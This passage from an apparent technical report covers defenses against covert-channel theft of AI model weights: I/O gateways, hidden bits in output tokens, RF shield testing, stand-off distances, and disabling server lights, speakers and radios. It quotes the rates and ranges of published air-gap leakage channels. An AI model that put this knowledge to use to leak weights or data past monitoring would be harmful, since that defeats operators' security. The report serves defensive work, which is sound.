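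A simple regenerator still passes on the timing of the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that addresses this, designed for treaty inspections in which neither side trusts the other's hardware. The gateway intercepts every packet, or small block of data, that passes between the data center and the outside world. It overwrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender could choose freely and fills unused space with zeros. Where a field has to be unpredictable, the gateway uses a random number to which both sides contributed, so that neither can hide a message in it. It then holds the packets in a buffer and releases them on a fixed schedule. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, which inspectors can later compare with the owner's records. An operator guarding its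 own weights can trust its own gateway and leave out the shared random numbers.

Buffering alone is not enough, because the number and order of packets can still carry information. On a 100 Gbit/s link with packets of about 200 bytes, a 10-millisecond buffer holds up to 625,000 packets, so choosing how many to send in each interval could convey 19 bits, or about 1,900 bit/s. The order of the packets could in theory convey over 1 Gbit/s if each packet belonged to a different connection. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore fix the number of packets per connection and the order of the connections, which leaves mainly the opening and closing of connections as a signal.

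The larger leak is in the contents of the model's answers. Even when inspectors rerun the model to check its answers, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that small, legitimate variations could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At their assumed 2,000 tokens per second per accelerator, the reference hall could leak 5.8 million bit/s, or a terabyte in 16 days. This worst case assumes that the hall runs at full capacity and the attacker controls every answer, but the rate is more than 200 times the 25,000 bit/s that keeps a one-terabyte model safe for ten years. An operator who serves a model to many users should secure the link that carries the answers before spending money on breaks in the coolant. Making the model's output exactly reproducible would close most of the leak, and Cankaya and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that this is possible with little loss of speed.

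Deliberate failures are a much slower channel. A server that cuts off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens at a chosen point conveys at most 13 bits. A cluster of 200,000 accelerators would have about 96 genuine hardware failures a day, and an attacker hiding among them could send about 1,000 bits a day. That is far too slow to leak model weights, but it could leak a key in about five hours.

Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the device but not built it. Their Python simulation ran at about 39 Mbit/s, far below the link's 100 Gbit/s, although they note that other researchers have built header-rewriting equipment that runs at full speed. The design assumes that the gateway is the only way out of the building and leaves radio, power-line and thermal channels to other defenses.

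## Testing a shield and keeping it intact

Most of the attenuation figures given so far are calculations or manufacturers' claims. An operator has to measure a finished hall to know how well it blocks radio, and the result may be out of date as soon as someone drills a hole for a new cable.

### How the measurement works

Testers place a transmitting and a receiving antenna a fixed distance apart with nothing between them and record the received power, P_ref. They then repeat the reading with the wall in between and record P_wall. The shielding effectiveness at that point and frequency is

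SE = 10 log₁₀(P_ref / P_wall)

To confirm 100 dB of attenuation, the receiver has to register one ten-billionth of the reference power. If its noise floor is only 80 dB below the reference, the test cannot show more than 80 dB, however good the wall is. The US Navy's ship-systems command therefore checks the dynamic range of its instruments, the span between the strongest and weakest signals they can measure, before it tests an enclosure (NAVSEA, 2005).

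For radio waves, USACE specifies that the antennas face each other with the wall between them, each 30 cm from the steel. For magnetic fields, it specifies a distance between the antennas of 60 cm plus the thickness of the wall. After taking a reading with the antennas fixed, the tester sweeps the receiving antenna by hand around the point to find hot spots. The tester then turns the transmitting antenna and repeats both steps, because a slot may block one orientation and pass the other.

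Sweeping also helps with reflections. Waves reflect inside a metal room and form peaks and nulls, which lie about 19 cm apart at 800 MHz. An antenna in a null could make a bad seam look good. An analysis co-written by Nyffeler found that resonances can change the electric field inside an enclosure by more than 40 dB.

### What a pass shows about a covert channel

IEEE 299, the general engineering standard, describes how to measure a shield's effectiveness but sets no pass mark. It applies to enclosures at least 2 m in every dimension, so it suits a hall or an eight-rack room but not a single rack. The NSA's test for 94-106 has both a method and a pass mark. *MIL-STD-188-125-1*, a US military standard, covers buildings that must keep working after a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which produces a pulse of radio energy that can damage electronics.

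The military standard is meant for keeping energy out, while a defense against covert channels has to keep it in. The direction matters little to the measurement, and much less than the range of frequencies, because a passive metal wall weakens a signal equally both ways.

| Test | Frequencies | Pass mark | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 299 | 9 kHz to 18 GHz | Set by the buyer | Whatever the contract omits |
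| NSA 94-106 | Set frequencies, 1 kHz to 10 GHz | 100 dB at 10 GHz | Magnetic signals below 1 kHz |
| *MIL-STD-188-125-1* | Up to 1 GHz | 80 dB at 1 GHz for pipes and vents | Radio above about 1 GHz |

Holes leak more as the frequency rises, so a shield that passes a test at 10 GHz will probably block lower frequencies too, but one tested only at 1 GHz may still leak at 2.4 GHz. The military standard requires pipes and vents to have a cutoff frequency of at least 1.5 GHz, so a vent could comply and still let a 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi signal through.

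All of these tests measure how much a wall weakens a signal, not the signal's original strength, and none covers sound, light or power draw.

### Tests during construction

USACE calls for three rounds of testing, because each stage of building hides part of the shield. While welders are still closing the seams, testers check every meter of them with a leak detector. An oscillator drives a current in the steel at about 100 kHz, and the tester runs a hand-held probe along the seam. At that frequency 3 mm of steel absorbs hundreds of decibels, so anything the probe picks up has come through a gap. Welders must repair any point where the reading jumps by more than 10 dB. The reference hall's shield has about 6 km of seams if it is built from 1.25 by 2.5 m sheets.

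The floor is the hardest surface to check. USACE covers it with 10 cm of concrete, so the leak test has to come before the pour. If the shield lies on the ground, nobody can put an antenna underneath, so the leak detector is the only electrical test. The US Air Force opposes pouring concrete over a floor shield because it makes testing and repair difficult, and requires a waiver for it. A leak in the floor would be hard to exploit, since the receiver would have to be in the soil or in a drain.

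Testers next check the whole shield with antennas, before wall finishes cover the seams. The final acceptance test repeats this check once the building is ready for use. *MIL-STD-188-125-1* sets stricter conditions, requiring the internal equipment and finishes to be in place and every opening to be in its normal operating state.

### How many test points the reference hall needs

USACE's rules are specific enough for an estimate. Testers measure every 3 m along joints and corner seams, at all corners, and at several points on each door, vent and filter box. The table applies the 3 m rule as a grid over the walls and ceiling but not the floor. It assumes 20 filter boxes, one for each power supply, plus four vents for fresh air and ten fiber tubes.

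| Location | Points each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling and walls | Grid of 3 m or less | 394 |
| 6 doors | 8 | 48 |
| 120 coolant pipes | 1 | 120 |
| 20 filter boxes | 8 | 160 |
| 4 air vents | 5 | 20 |
| 10 fiber tubes | 1 | 10 |
| All | | 752 |

Each point takes eight radio readings (fixed and swept, in two orientations and two frequency bands) and three magnetic readings, for a total of more than 8,000 across all points. The radio bands in this sequence stop at 1 GHz, and adding 10 GHz would take four more readings per point.

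USACE does not say how long each test point takes. If a point takes 20 minutes, including moving the antennas on both sides, a crew that measures for seven hours a day needs 36 working days, or about seven weeks. The crew has to do this twice, once before the finishes go on and once at acceptance. Under a stricter reading of the rule, with a point every 3 m along every joint between sheets, the total is about 1,650 points and nearly 16 weeks per round. Several crews could divide the work, but testing points on the ceiling would require lifts below and a safe walkway above.

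The same rules would require at least 38 test points for a shielded rack, or about 15,000 for 400 racks, which is about 20 times as many as for the hall. There is also little room inside a rack for an antenna. An operator using shielded racks would probably have to test samples at the factory and accept the rest without testing them. *Protection Maintenance and Surveillance*, a chapter of an older US Army engineering pamphlet, also recommends one outer shield over many small ones because it is easier to maintain.

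### How a shield deteriorates

A shield failure is not obvious, because the servers inside run just as well without the shield. The Army chapter lists what goes wrong: corroded or dirty door gaskets, corroded seams, cracked welds, lost ground connections, failed filters and cables added after construction. According to the chapter, these added cables typically pass through a simple hole drilled in the shield, away from the protected entry point.

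Filters can also fail unnoticed. A filter capacitor that fails as a short circuit disrupts the power, so someone investigates, but if it fails as an open circuit, the racks keep running and the filter blocks less. The chapter recommends testing filters with power flowing through them.

Doors wear out with use. USACE requires a properly maintained shielded door to keep its attenuation for 100,000 openings and at least 15 years, or about 18 openings a day. If the hall has one main entrance and a technician goes in and out every hour to replace hardware, each door opens 48 times a day and reaches 100,000 openings in under six years. The contract text specifies a counter on every door and a spare set of the springy metal contacts.

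Sliding doors held shut by air pressure need far less upkeep than doors with spring contacts, according to *Protection Maintenance and Surveillance*. An entrance with no moving parts is better still. At the US air-defense complex under a mountain in Colorado, people enter through a long metal corridor that acts as a waveguide below cutoff. The corridor works there because the rock removes the high frequencies of a nuclear pulse. A corridor 2.1 m high has a cutoff of about 70 MHz, so it would not stop an 800 MHz signal from leaving a data hall.

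Buildings also move. A 50 m sheet of steel grows by about 12 mm when it warms by 20 °C, and a floor can settle under its load. USACE tells designers to allow for settling, earthquakes and thermal expansion, but says its text does not cover the expansion joints that very large shields need. The reference hall would therefore need custom-engineered expansion joints, a kind of joint that tends to leak.

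Published figures for how much attenuation a working shield loses per year are hard to find, and there seem to be none for a large data hall. The fuller military guide to testing and upkeep, *MIL-HDBK-423, Military Handbook* (1993), is not public, according to the document library EverySpec. The nearest substitute is a planning figure from USACE, which recommends welded shields where 100 dB must last and associates bolted panels with about 50 dB of maintained attenuation and a service life of ten years or less. A panel room whose attenuation fell from 100 dB to 50 dB would let through 100,000 times as much power.

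### When to test again

*MIL-STD-188-125-1* requires a retest at least every seven years, and a repeat of the acceptance test around any new opening or repaired breach. An AI hall would often need these repeat tests. Replacing GB300 racks with Vera Rubin racks would raise the hall's power by almost 80%, which means more filters and probably more pipes through the shield. The operator could avoid much of the cutting by installing spare openings during construction, sealing them with welded plates and including them in the first acceptance test.

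The standard's design goals are fewer than 20 pipes and at most two commercial power feeds, but the reference hall has 120 pipes and 20 supplies.

A seven-year test interval is also too long for covert channels. A weak shield harms a military command post only if a nuclear pulse arrives before the repair, but a covert channel can use a leak every day. A leak that starts at a random time between tests lasts three and a half years on average before the next test, which is long enough to send a 70-billion-parameter model at 5,000 bit/s.

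### Built-in leak monitoring

Permanently installed equipment can find a leak much sooner. USACE asks for wires attached to the shield during construction, with their ends in a locked cabinet outside it, so that a technician can energize the steel and check for leaks at any time. Each section can cover at most 400 m², so the reference hall needs at least 13. The Army chapter describes an alternative that surrounds the building with three large loops of wire at right angles to one another. The loops produce a field at a fixed frequency, sensors inside measure what gets through, and staff compare the readings with those from the acceptance test.

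Neither arrangement measures the attenuation of the whole shield in decibels. Both detect changes, and they are good at finding a corroded seam or a cable that carries current through the wall, but much worse at finding a clean hole. By the slot formula used earlier, a 2 cm hole limits a shield to about 19 dB of attenuation at 800 MHz but still allows nearly 98 dB at 100 kHz, so a low-frequency monitor would probably miss a hole drilled for a glass fiber.

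Testing at two frequencies fixes this. Maintenance staff for SAFEGUARD, a US anti-missile system of the 1970s, tested doors, seams and openings at 200 kHz and 3 GHz and compared the results with the acceptance data to spot trends. An operator could automate this kind of test with a small 3 GHz transmitter inside the hall and receivers outside the doors and pipe entries. A rise in the received signal would trigger an alarm. NAVSEA looks for the same rise after fitting a fiber through an enclosure. This system would monitor only the shield, so finding an unknown transmitter would still require spectrum monitoring.

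### Testing an empty hall and a running one

An empty hall is easier to test because it is quiet, no racks block the walls, and a failed seam delays the opening without interrupting any work. The results can still be misleading, because the filters carry almost no current, the pipes may be dry, and a bare metal room reflects more strongly than one full of equipment.

*MIL-STD-188-125-1* therefore adds a test after the equipment is running. A transmitter outside illuminates the building, and instruments inside measure the field. Where the instruments lack the range to confirm the required attenuation, the standard accepts a result in which the test signal can't be detected above their own noise or the signals of the operating equipment. In a hall with 400 busy racks, the equipment's signals could hide a substantial leak.

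Reversing the arrangement, with the transmitter inside and the receiver outside, largely solves the problem because the shield then weakens the racks' noise along with the test signal. The transmitter doesn't need to be strong enough to disturb the servers. At 1 GHz, with simple antennas 60 cm apart, a 10-milliwatt signal that passes through a 100 dB wall would still arrive about 16 dB above the noise of an ordinary receiver listening to a 1 kHz band. Testers would have to choose frequencies that local broadcasters and phone networks don't use.

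The original design has to provide access to the shield. For large buildings, USACE suggests placing the shield at least 1 m inside the outer walls so that people can reach both sides, although it notes that cost and construction limit this. The gap would add about 9% to the floor area of the reference hall. With that access, the operator could run the full test on the empty hall and, once the racks are at full load, repeat it only at the 358 points around doors, pipes, filters, vents and fiber tubes. At 20 minutes per point, the repeat would take one crew about 17 working days, which is short enough to do every year.

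## Distance and controlled perimeters

If a door seal fails between two shield tests, distance still weakens the signal before anyone can record it. The US government calls a controlled perimeter "inspectable space," which NIST's glossary defines as any place where eavesdropping isn't practical or where someone has the legal authority to find and remove an eavesdropper. Under that definition, the right to search the ground matters more than a fence around it.

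The U.S. Air Force's *Emission Security Countermeasures Reviews* (2001) describes how Air Force staff drew such boundaries. They enclosed the area where a spy would run too great a risk of discovery, even if interception there was physically possible. Staff had to imagine a spy manager deciding whether to risk a trained technician and a set of expensive receivers. The boundary could include ground outside a base if a spy would feel exposed there. On foreign bases, it excluded ground that U.S. personnel could enter only with more than an hour's notice.

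This reasoning is weaker for an AI hall, because a modern receiver can be cheap and work unattended. A thief can hide one in a hedge and risk losing the equipment without risking arrest. The operator should therefore treat only ground that it can search as controlled, and search it often.

### Emission zones

Zoning allows equipment to radiate more if the nearest possible receiver is farther away. NSTISSC's *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995), from the US committee that then set rules for protecting classified communications, sorts facilities into three zones, with less than 20 m, 20 to 100 m, or more than 100 m of inspectable space. It also sorts equipment into three classes by how strongly it radiates, and gives installation advice for each of the nine combinations. It includes a hazard warning for ordinary computers in the two smaller zones but not in the largest. NATO's SDIP-27 standard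 also has three equipment levels and three zones, according to the trade site Test & Measurement Tips, though most of the details are classified.

A building's zone depends partly on its walls. Testers measure how much the building weakens radio signals in four bands between 10 MHz and 1 GHz, and compare this with the loss between two antennas 20 m apart in an open field. The U.S. Air Force sets its zones 16 dB apart. It estimates that a steel and concrete floor or ceiling weakens signals by about 20 dB, enough to move up one zone, and a brick wall by about 4 dB. Its figures for reinforced concrete conflict (20 dB for 6 inches but 12 dB for an 8-inch wall), so an operator should measure its own walls.

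Like the government's older measures, zones are meant for accidental emissions. Malicious code can be written to emit a signal that remains detectable at a long distance, so a zone rating is only a starting point against covert channels.

### What distance buys

In free space a radio signal spreads over a sphere, so its power falls with the square of distance. Moving the receiver from d₁ to d₂ costs it

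20 log₁₀(d₂ / d₁) decibels

Increasing the distance from 10 m to 500 m reduces the received power by 34 dB, to one part in 2,500. The table shows how much land each stand-off would require around the reference hall if it stood alone in the middle of its site. The last column gives the equipment class that Germany's federal information security office (BSI) requires for SECRET data at that distance, according to its *Availability of shielded devices*.

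| Stand-off | Loss compared with 10 m | Land needed | German class for SECRET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 6 dB | 0.7 hectares | Level A (strictest) |
| 100 m | 20 dB | 6 hectares | Zone 1 |
| 500 m | 34 dB | 109 hectares | Zone 2 |
| 1,000 m | 40 dB | 418 hectares | Zone 2 |

Beyond 1,000 m the requirement drops to Zone 3, which many unmodified commercial devices already meet. BSI still wants every individual device to pass an emission test before it handles classified data. In the reference hall, that would mean testing 7,200 compute trays.

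The first 100 m is a bargain. The step from 500 m to 1,000 m nearly quadruples the land and buys only 6 dB.

The free-space rule is wrong in several situations, sometimes in the attacker's favor. Within a sixth of a wavelength of a small source, the field falls faster than the rule predicts. That distance is 6 cm at 800 MHz but about 800 m at 60 kHz, so a fence protects very well against low-frequency signals. Near a wide source, the field falls more slowly than predicted. If racks all over a 50 m hall send the same signal, a receiver that moves from 10 m to 20 m away loses less than the predicted 6 dB, because it is only a little farther from most of the racks.

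A water pipe that runs past a rack can pick up its emissions and carry them to the fence with little loss, because pipes and cables don't spread a signal over a sphere. NSTISSC calls such pipes, ducts and wires fortuitous conductors, and the usual treatment is to insert a nonconducting section where they leave the inspectable space. NSTISSC also waives filters on the power supply if the building's transformer sits inside the inspectable space and carries an average load of at least 100 kVA. The reference hall draws more than 500 times that. The waiver makes sense for faint accidental signals buried under a large load, but slow power swings pass through transformers easily, as the Dominion grid record showed.

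A larger antenna can make up for most of the signal lost to distance. At 800 MHz, a 3 m dish collects about 23 dB more signal than a simple whip antenna, so it receives as well from 500 m as the whip would from 35 m. An attacker can also compensate by sending data more slowly. Moving the receiver from 10 m to 500 m weakens the signal by 34 dB, which means sending 2,500 times more slowly if the signal was already well below the noise. A key that would leak in one second at 10 m then takes about 42 minutes, a delay most attackers would accept. A theft of model weights that would take one month at 10 m takes two centuries.

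### How far demonstrated channels have reached

Most published radio channels work across a room. *BitJabber* (Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos) assumes a receiver one or two meters away, possibly behind a wall. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) tested three desktop PCs and measured a signal-to-noise ratio of 38 dB at 0.5 m and 8 dB at 7 m. This 30 dB drop is larger than the 23 dB expected in free space. Two of Guri's 2022 channels, *SATAn* and *COVID-bit*, had even shorter ranges.

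| Published | Channel | Sender | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | *BitJabber* | Memory in a desktop PC | 300,000 bit/s at point-blank range, 100,000 bit/s through 15 cm of concrete; about 3 m with a metal case |
| 2021 | *EMLoRa* | Memory in laptops, desktops and servers | A short key in a couple of minutes; up to 250 m |
| 2022 | *SATAn* | Drive cable in a desktop PC | 1 bit/s at about 1 m |
| 2022 | *COVID-bit* | Power supply of a PC | Up to 1,000 bit/s; about 2 m |
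| 2024 | *RAMBO* | Memory in desktop PCs | 1,000 bit/s at 3 m with 2 to 4% errors; 100 bit/s at 7 m without errors |

*EMLoRa* is the exception, and it matters most for a data center because it worked on servers. In *When LoRa Meets EMR*, Shen, Liu and colleagues borrowed the signaling method of LoRa, a radio standard for low-power devices with a range of kilometers. The sender spreads each symbol over a sweep of frequencies, and a receiver that knows the sweep can recombine the symbol while the noise stays spread out. Using an inexpensive software radio, they decoded the signal up to 250 m away, and in a public area 120 m from the building that held the sender.

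No other group seems to have repeated the 250 m result. Yu, Fu and colleagues object that most demonstrations with memory emissions depend on an ideal radio environment and a stationary layout. Earlier claims have also held up poorly when retested. Zhan and colleagues found that *GSMem*, an older memory channel, had a bit error rate of 38 to 50% through concrete walls, which makes it useless there. Other work on the processor distorts the *EMLoRa* signal and forces the sender to slow down, so a busy AI server would probably leak data more slowly than a quiet one. Still, operators shouldn't assume that the longest published range is wrong.

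Separately from their 250 m result, Shen and colleagues got a signal through a shield of up to 78 dB. Suppose that 78 dB, relative to the signal at one meter, is the most loss their receiver can tolerate, and that an attacker improves on it by 22 dB. Shen and colleagues expect a gain of 22 to 70 dB from a directional antenna and a better amplifier, although the upper end looks too high because an amplifier strengthens the noise along with the signal. The defender then needs a total loss of 100 dB, which distance alone would provide only at 100 km. With a 60 dB hall shield, distance must provide the other 40 dB, which takes 100 m of controlled ground. A shield that actually delivers 100 dB would need almost no controlled ground.

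This estimate is probably pessimistic for the unshielded case. In free space, a signal that survives 78 dB of loss should reach 8 km, but their signal reached 250 m, so walls and terrain must have absorbed a good deal of it. The estimate is optimistic in another respect, because a hidden transmitter could be much stronger than a memory chip. A transmitter 30 dB stronger would extend the 100 m to about 3 km, and at that distance the operator should buy more shielding rather than more land.

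### Receivers that get inside, or close

A fence does not protect against a receiver that someone carries through the gate. The table compares five hard cases with a simple receiver 500 m away, using the free-space rule and ignoring walls.

| Receiver | Assumed distance | Signal compared with 500 m | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician's phone or watch | 1 m | 54 dB stronger | No personal devices; search at the door |
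| Device left in the hall | 5 m | 40 dB stronger | Escorts; no wireless equipment |
| Neighboring tenant | 3 m | 44 dB stronger | Sole occupancy |
| Drone over the roof | 50 m | 20 dB stronger | Shielded roof |
| Van on a road at the fence | 100 m | 14 dB stronger, or 37 dB with a 3 m dish | More stand-off |

The most developed public rules on phones are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), the detailed rules behind ICD 705. They rate portable devices as low risk (calculators), medium risk (voice-only cell phones) or high risk (smartphones and anything else with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, which would include most smartwatches). Only low-risk devices may enter, so staff must first reduce the risk of any others, for example by disabling a microphone. Medical devices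 go through a separate review. Anyone allowed to bring in a device signs an agreement that lets the government seize and examine it.

These rules address devices that record or transmit, and they class receive-only radios and pagers as low-risk. That classification is wrong for covert channels, because the thief needs a receiver with some memory. The optional phone detectors have the same weakness, since they find transmitters, and a phone in airplane mode can record without transmitting. An AI operator should also ban receivers and physically search people on entry and exit. A company cannot seize a phone as a government can, but it can make consent to a search a condition of entry. It can also issue laptops and tools that never leave the hall, so that technicians have no reason to bring their own.

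Escorts make it harder to plant a device in the hall, such as a doctored camera, a leak sensor or a second compromised server. The U.S. Air Force also requires a gap between classified equipment and any radio transmitter, from 2 m for machines with the weakest emissions to 10 m for those with a radiation zone of more than 100 m. Under the 10 m rule, wireless sensors and phone repeaters probably can't go anywhere in a 40 by 50 m hall with 400 racks, because no spot is likely to be 10 m from every rack. The gap wouldn't stop a deliberately planted receiver, since moving it from 2 m to 10 m weakens the signal by only 14 dB. The sweeps covered below are meant to find such receivers.

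Inspectable space is three-dimensional, and an operator who buys the land around a hall usually still can't control the air above it. A steel and concrete roof that attenuates signals by 20 dB would cancel the advantage that a drone at 50 m has over a receiver at 500 m. Hovering time also limits how much data a drone can collect. Half an hour at 100,000 bit/s yields 22 megabytes, which is enough for keys and some source code but not for model weights. A drone that lands on the roof can stay much longer, so guards need to check the roof too.

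The van is harder to deal with because it may be parked there legally. Guards can note a vehicle that stays for hours, but they can't search it. An attacker might also use a LoRa gateway that another company has installed nearby for its own purposes. In *TEMPEST-LoRa*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) sent data from a computer's video cable to ordinary commercial LoRa equipment, which suggests this is possible, although AI servers rarely drive a monitor.

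### Shared buildings, city plots and dedicated campuses

Renting space in a shared building, known as colocation, gives up most of the protection that distance provides. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, put colocation at more than 90% of public data centers and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. A rival tenant may be one rack away. Local contractors constantly swap servers and could plant a device, and landlords rarely tell tenants who the others are. The article argues for tighter policy and cites no theft by covert channel, but its account of who can get close to a rack holds without such a case.

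The old zone tables barely cover data centers shared by several tenants. NSTISSC warns that extra precautions may be necessary when the inspectable space extends less than 8 m or when a facility shares a wall, floor or ceiling with areas that nobody can inspect. BSI's smallest zone starts beyond 8 m. A tenant has no right to search the cage next door, so the neighbor's floor meets neither the practical nor the legal part of the definition of inspectable space. Sole occupancy solves this only if it includes the floors above and below, and the power and cooling that tenants would otherwise share.

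A whole building on a city plot is better. On a square plot of two hectares, the reference hall would have about 45 m of its own ground on each side, and a receiver at the boundary would pick up a signal 13 dB weaker than one at 10 m. The estimate above calls for 100 m with a 60 dB shield, so at 45 m the operator would need about 7 dB more shielding.

Dedicated campuses can have far more room than any of these figures require. Meta's site in Richland Parish, Louisiana, covered 2,250 acres, or 9.1 square kilometers, when the company announced it in 2024. A hall in the middle of a square site that size would be about 1.5 km from the fence. Most halls are closer to the fence than that, though, and other buildings on the campus bring their own staff and contractors, so the relevant distance is from each hall to the nearest place where the operator doesn't control access.

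A US rule from January 2025 would have required companies to keep model weights on separate servers from other companies' data, but it would have allowed the other companies' servers in the next rack. Shah and Feldman describe the rule as effectively dead.

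## Servers without radios, speakers, microphones or indicator lights

A fence and searches at the door keep strangers' receivers away from the racks, but equipment already in the hall can also send and receive messages. A status light can send one by blinking, and a camera or temperature sensor can pick one up. An operator who plans ahead can remove or disable many of these parts cheaply.

### What a server and its rack contain

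Manufacturers don't seem to publish lists of the parts that could carry a covert channel, so the table below is based on general server design. An operator would have to check the table against the parts list of the model it buys.

| Part | Can send | Can sense | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi and Bluetooth modules | Radio | Radio | Remove |
| Speakers and buzzers | Sound | Sound | Remove |
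| Microphones and cameras | Infrared light, from some cameras | Sound, light | Remove |
| Hard disks | Sound, magnetic fields | Vibration | Replace with solid-state drives |
| Contactless badge readers | Short-range radio | Radio | Move outside the shield |
| Indicator lights | Light | Little | Cover or switch off |
| Power and temperature sensors | Little | Power draw, heat | Keep, but restrict access to readings |
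| Fans | Sound, vibration | Little | Keep in GB300 racks |
| Power supplies and voltage regulators | Sound, varying current | Power draw | Keep |
| Processors and memory | Radio, magnetic fields, heat | Heat | Keep |
| Management controller | Sets lights and fan speeds | Reads the other sensors | Keep and protect |

Removing parts from a device can also remove some of its functions. In his 2024 review, Guri gives the example of a computer that can no longer play sound, and concludes that hardening devices this way is less practical on a wide scale. That is a fair objection for office computers, but a compute tray has no use for a speaker. Some servers offer an optional wireless module so that a technician can manage them from a phone, and the buyer can leave it out.

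A machine without a radio module still emits radio waves. Guri's review covers *AIR-FI*, which produced signals at Wi-Fi frequencies without Wi-Fi hardware, and *LANTENNA*, which used Ethernet cables as transmitters. A Wi-Fi module is still the first part to remove, because it can send millions of bits per second and can also receive.

### Sound from machines without speakers

Security policies often ban speakers from sensitive computers, creating what researchers call an audio gap. Two experiments show that software can still make such computers produce sound. *Fansmitter*, published in June 2016, used malicious code to switch a desktop computer's fan between two speeds, which a phone in the same room told apart by pitch. *POWER-SUPPLaY* (Guri, May 2020) used the power supply instead, rapidly changing the processor's load to make transformers and capacitors vibrate audibly.

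| Sender | Distance | Rate | Errors | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop fan | 1 m | 0.25 bit/s | Not reported | 17 minutes |
| Desktop fan | 8 m | 0.17 bit/s | Not reported | 26 minutes |
| Desktop power supply | 0.6 m | 60 bit/s | None | 4 seconds |
| Desktop power supply | 2.4 m | 10 bit/s | 5% | 26 seconds |
| Another desktop's power supply | 6 m | 5 bit/s | 1.2% | 51 seconds |

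The fan figures are based on little evidence. Each test sent only eight bits, in a laboratory with seven workstations and the air conditioning running. The times for sending a key would also be about a third longer if they included the synchronizing bits that *Fansmitter* adds to each block of data.

In the paper's detailed results, the power supply transmitted at 50 bit/s only up to one meter, on a small office PC, and one bit in ten was wrong at that distance. The headline claim of 50 bit/s from five meters combines the fastest rate with a long distance. The conclusion gives a range of 2.5 m. The paper's 6 m result came from a desktop whose specifications it doesn't list.

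Servers looked less promising as senders. Guri tested one, an IBM machine with two 750-watt power supplies, and measured a signal only 10 to 20 dB above the background from 20 cm away. He left it out of the data tests. Sound from a small source fades by 20 dB between 20 cm and 2 m, so at 2 m the server's signal would have been no louder than the laboratory's background noise, and a GB300 hall is much noisier than that laboratory.

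An AI rack might still be a stronger sender than that server. A GB300 rack draws about 90 times as much power as the IBM server's supplies could deliver, and Guri found that using more processor cores made the signal stronger. The rack's power supplies feed all its trays, so any one tray has less effect on them. But the voltage regulators on each board respond only to that board's load, and they contain the same kinds of components as the power supplies. Nobody seems to have tested whether the regulators can send data in a data hall.

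Given these results, removing speakers offers an operator limited protection. Published speaker channels reach 10 to 166 bit/s. If only the fans remain, the attacker's rate drops by a factor of at least 40, but a noisy power supply can match a speaker at close range. A fan channel requires control over fan speed, which an operator can restrict, but the power-supply code ran as an ordinary program with no special privileges. Any running code can vary the load, so the remaining defenses against the power-supply channel are steadier power draw, masking noise and keeping microphones out.

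Removing other moving parts eliminates the channels that depend on them. Guri reports 3 bit/s at up to two meters for a channel based on hard-disk noise, which solid-state drives don't make. Vera Rubin racks now come without fans as standard, although *Fansmitter* dismissed water cooling as impractical for wide deployment.

### Sensors as receivers

A covert channel between two machines in the same hall needs a sensor in the receiving machine. In the SL5 design, the machines around a Weight Enclave may run code that has not passed full human review. If they share a room with the enclave, malicious code on one of them could use such a sensor to pick up a signal from a machine that holds the weights. The data would still be inside the air gap, but it would have bypassed the hardware cap on the enclave's outgoing traffic.

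Banning microphones alone doesn't remove every receiver of sound. *MOSQUITO*, another experiment in Guri's review, passed data between two computers that had speakers but no microphones, because a speaker can also work in reverse. Other sensors can pick up signals too:

- Phones contain accelerometers and gyroscopes. Guri has used the first to read fan vibrations through a table and the second to pick up ultrasound. Disabling a phone's microphone, which the US rules for secure rooms accept as a way to reduce its risk, leaves both sensors working.
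- Security cameras often have infrared lamps for night vision. The *aIR-Jumper* experiment used the lamps to send data and the cameras to receive it, so a camera network could carry signals both ways.
- Temperature sensors can detect a neighboring computer heating up and cooling down. At the 8 bits per hour that thermal channels have reached, a key would take 32 hours.

An operator can't remove temperature and power sensors, because chips need them to avoid overheating and technicians need them to find faults, but it can restrict which software reads them, how often and how precisely. Suppose a power meter takes one reading per second, can distinguish 100 levels, and reports to a building-management system with an outside connection. Malicious code that controls the load could then send a 256-bit key in about 39 seconds. Reporting a single reading every 15 minutes would stretch that to about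 ten hours. The operator can keep the detailed readings on a network that never leaves the protected area.

The SL5 Standard's zones don't fully cover power meters. Thiergart and colleagues define a Black Zone as an area with no network path to protected information. An electrical room could qualify even though a meter there measures the power that protected machines draw. Their requirement for dedicated power conditioning addresses the wiring, but the operator must still decide where the meter's readings go.

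### Indicator lights

Every tray, network switch and power shelf has small lights that show power, faults and network activity. Guri's review reports that a keyboard light can send hundreds of bits per second to an optical sensor, and that similar channels use the lights on routers, network cards and hard drives. Cameras, including ones on drones, can read such lights from tens or hundreds of meters away with a line of sight.

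One camera can also watch many lights at once. At 60 frames per second, it might read 30 bit/s from a single light. If malicious code controlled 1,000 lights in its view, the camera could collect 30,000 bit/s, which exceeds the total leakage limit of about 25,000 bit/s needed to keep a one-terabyte model safe for ten years. The attacker would have to control lights on many machines and keep a camera in place for years, so keys and source code are more likely targets than weights.

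There seem to be no published tests that compare ways of masking lights. The table compares them by how they work.

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness | What maintenance loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque tape | Malicious code can't undo it | Someone must apply it to 7,200 trays and check it | Fault and locator lights, until someone peels it off |
| Solid rack doors or covers | Hide all the lights on one side at once | Can block air; useless when open | Lights are visible only with the door open |
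| Switching lights off in firmware | Quick and reversible | Code that controls the management controller can turn them on again | Little, if technicians can turn on one light at a time |
| Windowless hall | Stops every receiver outside | Doesn't affect cameras inside | Nothing |
| No cameras facing the racks | Removes the most capable receiver inside | Relies on searches and guards | Video records of repairs |

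Turning off indicator lights in firmware is convenient, but it fails against an attacker who already has code on the machines, which is the attacker this measure is meant to stop. Covering the lights with tape is crude but much harder to defeat. At one minute per tray, one person could tape the reference hall's compute trays in about 120 hours, and switches and power shelves would take additional time. Black electrical tape is safer than metal foil, which can cause a short circuit if it falls onto live contacts.

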